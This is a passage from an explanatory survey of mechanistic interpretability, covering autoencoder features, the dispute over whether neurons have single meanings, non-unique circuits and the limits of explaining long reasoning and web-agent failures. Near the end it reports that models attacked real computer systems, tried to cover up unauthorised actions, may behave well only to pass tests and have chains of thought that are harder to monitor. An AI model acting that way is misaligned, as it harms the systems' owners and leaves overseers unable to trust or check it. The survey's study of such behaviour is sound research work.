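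The autoencoder could instead learn one feature for each combination. The arrow for "red square" points halfway between the arrows for "red" and "square", and a single feature at strength √2 (about 1.41) rebuilds the activation exactly. This lowers the penalty, so training favours the combined features even if the network works out colour and shape separately. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 combined features but only 20 separate ones, so the result also depends on how many features the researchers allow.

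In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues found that they could split an autoencoder's feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Researchers have also found features with gaps. A feature for words that begin with S, for example, may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already covers the first letter, and training favors using fewer features.

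Even the random starting weights affect which features training produces. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same activations from a Llama model, changing only the starting weights, and found that about 30% of the features were shared. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports something similar for transcoders, the networks used to build attribution graphs. Many transcoder features reproduced single neurons of the original model. The rest varied between training runs, although many of them stood for recognisable concepts.

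A feature that appears in one run but not another may still be real, just as two people who each write down a thousand English words can produce different lists of real words. But if the features were a complete list of the network's parts, separate runs ought to produce the same ones.

In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts as directions in their activations, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all concepts this way. Successful probes and interventions support the weak version but not the strong one, because researchers only learn about the concepts they manage to find. An example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how the strong version could fail. A programmer complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a fair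 description of how it played, but no line of the program contained such a rule. The tendency came from many other rules acting together. If a language model had a tendency like that, an accurate list of its features could still leave the tendency out.

### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Researchers turned to autoencoders because so many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, that is, to have several unrelated meanings. Their standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. They usually attributed polysemanticity to superposition.

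Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the start-up Goodfire, disputes this explanation, which Cammarata had helped establish as one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*. After looking again at the pictures that activate the neuron, Cammarata decided that it detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car share.

The new label implies which other pictures should activate the neuron. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames activate it too, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

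The Dobermann and the snail are more useful evidence than the flames, because people can easily find something in common between things after the fact. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball, who is hopeful about Cammarata's idea, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin. The link is that all of them are made in Italy. One would want to know whether the neuron ignored a shotgun made in Belgium before accepting that label.

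Cammarata thinks most apparently mixed neurons come from what the essay calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each meaning is a short step from the one before, though they might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron. In superposition, by contrast, a network puts concepts together because they rarely occur at the same time, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings would reveal almost nothing about the others.

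Another neuron, in a frontier language model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to scrambled-looking strings in web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata, quoted in AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, describes checking these cases. The web addresses used a standard encoding and contained "pr" words once decoded. The Bengali also fit the pattern when translated.

Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. To investigate the cause, Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for all kinds of car where a larger network had several,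 rather than mixing unrelated things, which superposition would predict.

This is good evidence that bad design caused the confusion in that one network, though Cammarata himself judged which neurons were easy to interpret. It doesn't refute superposition elsewhere. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, write that there is ample evidence for it. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. It contains a proof that, if concepts are rare and distinct and activations can't be negative, the best arrangement gives each concept its own neuron. When there are too few neurons for that, the best arrangement spreads concepts over many neurons.

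Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the neurons' contributions would overlap in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream, a list of 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 such vectors can be at right angles to one another, so a researcher who studied the residual stream would still have to separate the contributions.

*Signal in the Noise* gives some support to Cammarata's view that the mixing isn't random. Two small models showed interference between concepts that seem unrelated, and interventions that exploited it had predictable effects on larger models from other families. If each network had combined its concepts arbitrarily, the same pairs would be unlikely to interfere in all of them. But the result doesn't explain what the paired concepts have in common.

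### Counting neurons and poles

The figure from the essay that spread most widely is that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. A pole is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can have. In recent language models a neuron computes two weighted sums, *g* and *u*, and combines them:

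activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

The function SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and maps a large negative one to nearly zero, so *g* acts as a gate. If *g* is 5, the activation is about 10 when *u* is 2 and about −10 when *u* is −2. If *g* is −5, the activation is close to zero unless *u* is very large in magnitude. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. The two kinds of activation can occur on different texts and serve different functions.

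Even if 90% of poles have one main job, the share of neurons that do may be lower. A neuron that responded to legal language with positive activations and to cooking with negative ones would count as two poles with one job each.

People compared the 90% with a figure from 2023, when a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. That project used a much stricter test. A language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, a model used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation token by token, and the score depended on how well the predictions matched its real activations. The new audit tests whether the things that activate a pole belong together. A neuron could pass the audit and fail the older test, for instance if it had a single function that the 2023 explaining model could not describe well enough. In thezvi, Mowshowitz says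 that 1.7% and 90% are not a like-for-like comparison.

Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL and estimated, according to Hindustan Times, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. If those judgements were right, a sample of that size would put the share across the whole model within about four percentage points of 70%. Since the model is the same one as in 2023, the whole difference between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools and a different standard.

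Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on several choices. One is how far to count weak activations, since a neuron that activates strongly for the *Titanic* also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Another is whether to count equivalent idioms in two languages as one meaning or two. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and would have preferred to give no single score, but included one only because early readers felt lost without it. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and looked only at strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

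Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines "a single meaning" too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Some OpenAI employees were far more enthusiastic, and one thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire.

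### Testing the labels by their effects

Potts and Nanda were responding to an essay before its technical paper came out on 10 November. The paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

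Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%, so most of what these neurons contribute comes from their strongest activations. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped each neuron's activations into modes by the job they did. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

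The team also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a model that read a description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random texts with 95% accuracy. But someone who knows only that a neuron responds to Colorado can easily tell a passage about Denver from a random one, so the result is weak evidence about whether the neuron also responds to Utah.

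A harder test involved removing the neuron. This makes the model's predictions worse, and the researchers tried to repair the damage by putting back activations that another model had simulated from the description alone:

share restored = (loss without the neuron − loss with simulated activations) / (loss without the neuron − lowest loss that restoring it could reach)

If removal raised the loss by 0.010 and restoring the neuron could undo 0.008 of that, a description that undid 0.004 would score 50%. The descriptions scored 73% for strong activations. This score is much better evidence than a fuzzing score because it depends on how the neuron affects the model's predictions. A random network predicts badly with or without the neuron, so there would be nothing to restore.

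The paper's conclusion is milder than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic" and claim only that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (posted by inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But they have so many more neurons that the number needed rose in every family of ordinary, or dense, models.

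| Family | Size in weights | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of its activations. If we count those neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by kind. They have not yet checked whether this is true of the model that Goodfire tested, and they plan a separate test of the 90% claim.

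### Naming a neuron by what it writes

Whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on whether researchers look at its inputs or its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more probable, because the software is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron did not mention John.

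Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, labelled each neuron by what it adds to the residual stream, which they read with a version of the Jacobian lens. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, so the researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

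Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that the network uses a part researchers have named, because later layers receive the neuron's effect on the residual stream. But this claim is narrower than saying that a neuron has one meaning. The neuron that writes "John" contributes one thing to the answer, but a researcher can't tell from that name when it will do so.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

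A network may use units larger than neurons, even where studying neurons gives good results. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which small sets of neurons did arithmetic by methods such as detecting the range a number falls in, much like the approximate path that Claude uses to add 36 and 59. No single neuron in these sets does the sum. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats neurons, learned features and patterns across whole populations as descriptions at different scales, any of which may be right for a particular computation.

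The labels also depend on the texts that researchers use. Shone and Dunlap list this among the old objections to neurons, citing a 2021 study in which explanations changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) would like to see Goodfire's methods tried on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. A description that works on ordinary writing may fail on these inputs, and unexpected behaviour is one of the main things interpretability researchers hope to explain.

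Nanda also worries that a neuron for pointed objects might do one thing alone and something quite different when a neuron for socks is also active. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a list of what each neuron means on its own doesn't cover what they do together. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be correct, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how a model uses it to reach an answer.

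## How complete are explanations of a network's reasoning?

Anyone with a copy of a network's weights can record every activation, reproduce it by running the same input again, and edit it partway through the computation. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain. Steinemann and colleagues could record at most 203 of a monkey's parietal neurons at once, and no monkey makes the same decision twice in exactly the same state. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, therefore argue that the obstacle to a theory of neural networks is complexity, not opacity. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study gives this some support, since they had complete access to the chip and still couldn't find out how it worked.

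### Many circuits can fit the same behaviour

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit that gives the same answers as the whole network. Other circuits may do so too. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network that makes this easy to check. It reads two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and has six components:

- A passes on *y*.
- B and C each pass on *x*.
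- D and E each give 1 if *x* and *y* differ, and 0 if they are the same.
- F always gives 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. B and C cancel each other, as do D and E, and F adds nothing, so the output always equals *y*. The table lists the circuits without F that give the right output for every input when the components outside the circuit are set to zero.

| Components in the circuit | How the circuit arrives at *y* |
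| --- | --- |
| A | Passes it on |
| B or C, with D or E (four circuits) | Works it out from *x* and whether the inputs differ |
| A with B and C, or A with D and E (two circuits) | Passes it on, alongside a pair that cancels |
| A, B, C, D and E | Passes it on, alongside two pairs that cancel |

Each of these eight also works with F added, so 16 of the 64 possible circuits reproduce the network perfectly. Some contain quite different procedures from others. All 16 give the same outputs, so comparing outputs can't show which one explains the network.

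In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found many circuits that fitted the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, several passed the usual intervention tests on one network, and one algorithm could match several different parts of the network equally well.

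Intervening on the whole network narrows the choice of explanations. In the toy network, A alone is enough to produce the right answer, but disabling B while everything else runs gives the wrong answer whenever *x* is 1, so an explanation that includes only A is incomplete. Researchers may accept several working explanations if they only want to predict or control a network, but they need to choose between them to find out whether it follows the same steps as a person.

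### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers often test whether a network follows an algorithm by swapping intermediate results between inputs. Suppose a network is given four items and should output yes if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. The correct answer for red, red, blue, blue is yes. One algorithm first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Replacing the first pair's result with the result from an input that begins red, green changes the algorithm's answer to no. Researchers make the equivalent swap inside the network and check whether its answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

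To make the swap, they need to know which activations hold the result for the first pair. It may be spread over many neurons, so they train a translator, *φ*, which converts a layer's activations into another list of the same length with the result in known positions:

new activation = *φ*⁻¹(swap(*φ*(*h*₁), *φ*(*h*₂)))

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations for the two inputs, *swap* copies the chosen positions from the second list to the first, and *φ*⁻¹ translates the result back. Most researchers allow only linear translators, which can do nothing more complicated than rotate the list.

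Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it solves. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The network solves the task.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs never produce identical activations.
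- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.

Under the fourth assumption, a sufficiently powerful translator can recover the exact input from the activations. It can then run the algorithm and put the result in the right position. When translating back, it can choose an activation that makes the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer. The match is then perfect, but the algorithm is in the translator. A network that sorted eight cards could therefore match both selection sort and merge sort if it had enough layers.

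Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with four items, where a flexible translator reached over 80% accuracy in small networks with random weights. They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm chooses the name based on which pattern the order of the names follows. A flexible translator made this algorithm fit models with random weights perfectly, even though such models can't do the task.

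The theorem proves that a perfect translator exists, but training may not find one. When Sutter and colleagues trained translators for an algorithm that copied the first item before calculating the answer, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of translator they trained. A translator's accuracy was also low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training, so testing on new material is one way to catch a false match.

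Restricting the translator to linear functions also helps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear translator's accuracy followed the model's own skill much more closely during training. But this restriction assumes that the network stores information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. The Texas swap in Claude is less exposed to the original problem because the researchers trained the transcoder to reproduce the output of the model's neurons, not to make the swap succeed.

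### The cost of looking for the smallest circuit

If many circuits fit, researchers could prefer the smallest. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which can form 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, circuits even ignoring its neurons. Testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 10²⁶ years.

A faster method might avoid testing every possible circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether such a method exists for many versions of the search. They proved that many versions are NP-hard, even in shallow networks. If the standard assumption about hard problems is true, no fast method can solve these versions or guarantee even a nearly smallest circuit. They also found more modest searches that are feasible.

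Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia Theorem applies here too. A proof of this kind covers the hardest possible networks, and the networks that training produces may be easier. The proof still means that nobody can promise a fast search that works on every network.

The usual shortcut is to start with the whole network and delete components one at a time, keeping each deletion if the rest still gives the right answers. In the toy network, this removes F and then gets stuck with the other five. Deleting B alone leaves C with nothing to cancel it, and the same goes for every other single deletion, although A would have been enough. What a search can promise depends on how many tests it runs. Here are rough figures for a network of 1,000 components:

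| Search | Tests needed | What the result guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatedly halving the range to search | About 10 | At least one component is essential |
| Deleting one component at a time until nothing more can go | Up to about 500,000 | No single component can go, though several together might |
| Trying every circuit | About 10³⁰¹ | No smaller circuit works |

Hadad and colleagues improve the test itself. Researchers normally check a circuit on a sample of inputs, and a tiny change to one of those inputs may be enough to make the circuit and the network disagree. Hadad and colleagues instead use software that calculates limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. They feed the same input to the network and the circuit and have the software prove that

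|circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)| ≤ *δ*

for every input *z* within a small distance of a test image, where *δ* is the largest difference they will accept. Their circuits held up over these ranges far better than circuits from standard methods. They worked with image-recognition networks that researchers commonly use to test such software, which are much smaller than language models.

### From one token to a long chain

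Lindsey and colleagues found that attribution graphs gave a satisfactory explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph explains how a model chose one token, but a model may write thousands of tokens when working on a hard problem.

Suppose an answer depends on ten key tokens in a chain of thought, and the graph for each token has a one-in-four chance of being useful. If those chances were independent, all ten graphs would be useful about once in a million attempts. The chances probably aren't independent, since tokens on the same subject may all be easy or all be hard to trace. Even so, explaining a whole chain is clearly much harder than explaining one step.

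Even ten good graphs could miss the main decision. The graph for the five-hundredth token takes the previous 499 as given. It may show how 21 × 2 became 42, but that approach may have been set hundreds of tokens earlier. With the attention scores fixed, the graphs also can't explain why the model drew on one earlier line of its working and not another. Because the software chooses each token partly at random, a different token early on could have led to a different argument. To find out how much an early step mattered, researchers would have to restart the model from that point many times and compare the results.

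The problem gets worse when a model acts as an agent, taking a series of actions to complete a task. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights as it used live websites. At every step the model received a list of available actions, but about a third of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

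A linear probe at the end of the prompt could often predict a bad action before the model had written anything. Given one bad action and one valid one, it rated the bad one more likely to be bad 80% of the time. Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the bad actions and turned 7% of the valid ones bad. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of bad ones would fall from 33% to about 10%.

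Aghzal and colleagues had much less success finding the cause. Adjusting the attention heads and neurons that seemed most relevant corrected at most 8.9% of the bad actions. Patching showed that the list of actions influenced the model's choice, but not why a particular list led to a bad choice. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same action before and could recover it from its own history, so scrambling the list made no difference. Good and bad runs were also hard to compare, because a single different action put the agent on another page with another history. The probe's direction lost much of its steering effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions.

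### Solving problems or understanding everything

The web agent shows that researchers can correct many errors without knowing their cause. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has come to prefer methods that help with practical tasks like this. In 2025 it reported that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than classifiers that used features from sparse autoencoders, especially on kinds of request that hadn't appeared in training.

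Probes have an advantage in such a test because researchers train them on labelled examples of exactly what they want to detect, while an autoencoder has to rebuild everything in the activations and loses some information. An autoencoder may still be useful for finding something nobody thought to label. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for general readers, reports similar disappointments elsewhere. For example, a feature that researchers labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

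In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues explained the DeepMind team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and where interpretability researchers have an advantage. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model registers that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

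Leo Gao of OpenAI replied soon afterwards that full understanding is still worth pursuing. Gao thinks knowing the mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model behaves well only to pass its tests. Gao and colleagues had trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. This let them trace complete small circuits, including one that ends quoted text in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. But such models need far more computation to train and run than ordinary ones of similar ability, and the models people use aren't built this way. Some other researchers are also hopeful, including Cammarata, whose disputed claim about neurons with one main job appears in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*.

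Some kinds of understanding also don't require an account of every part. Simon and colleagues want a theory of how networks learn that would predict broad quantities, such as how well a network will perform after training, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They compare such a theory to physics and interpretability to biology, and say a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. Such a theory could predict these quantities well without explaining how a model reasoned from Dallas to Austin.

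Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has moved towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting bad behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, such as describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

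Chains of thought may become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know why the models did this, and they can't wait for a complete theory. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, may widen as models grow.

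### Beliefs and goals as well as concepts

Investigators who ask why a model attacked a computer system probably want to know what it was trying to achieve and what it took to be true. People explain each other's actions in the same way, by citing beliefs and desires, as in "She took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry." A list of active concepts, such as umbrella, rain and dryness, doesn't show what she believed or wanted.

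In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that interpretability researchers look for propositional attitudes in AI systems. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a claim, such as believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain or thinking rain 70% likely. Chalmers calls the project propositional interpretability and its central challenge thought logging, which means building a system that records an AI's relevant attitudes over time. If a model were asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the log might record that it believes Dallas is in Texas and has the goal of naming the state's capital.

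Current methods give only a partial record of a network's reasoning. Features for Dallas and Texas could both be active whether a model represents that Dallas is in Texas, that it isn't, or that a user wrongly thinks it isn't. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how the model combines concepts and what it does with the result. A record of activations would also miss much of what a model knows, because that knowledge stays in the weights until a question calls for it. And a goal may have no pattern of its own, as with the chess program that seemed to want its queen out early but had no rule for this.

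Some recent results come closer to what Chalmers has in mind. The finding that Claude Opus 4.6 trusted its own sum over the rigged code tool amounts to a claim about what the model took to be true. But nobody can reliably produce such entries for a whole conversation, let alone check that none are missing.

### What it takes to call something a mechanism

Interpretability researchers also need to agree on how much each kind of experiment can establish. In November 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Zhimin Hu and four colleagues, set out principles for inferring a mechanism from a finding, many of them drawn from mistakes neuroscientists have already made. The paper advises researchers to allow for the effects of their measuring method and to treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. They should then ask whether the network uses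 the information they found, what function the part holding it serves, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in other conditions or networks.

Knowing that a part matters is different from knowing what it does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) also draw this distinction in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, which suggests that the region produces the song. But after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing had upset other regions that depend on this one. Removing an attention head from a language model can also mislead researchers. Later components partly compensate for the missing head, to an extent that varies with the input, so the head can look less important than it is.

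Combining interventions can reveal how parts work together. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of the front of its cortex predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown. Aghzal and colleagues likewise changed groups of components together in the five web-agent adjustments they report in detail, but none revealed a clear organisation.

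The last of these principles partly answers the problem of many explanations. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training and across models of different sizes, even though the components that carried it out changed. Similarly, separately trained autoencoders may find different individual features that cover the same broader region of the activations. An explanation could therefore describe the procedure correctly even if its list of parts is not the only possible one, and Marr would compare a machine with a person at the level of the procedure.

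But researchers have mostly found such stable algorithms in narrow tasks with fixed inputs, such as working out whom Kristi gave the mango to. Aghzal and colleagues found that an agent's decisions drew on different information from one case to the next. Nobody has identified a stable procedure behind a long piece of reasoning.
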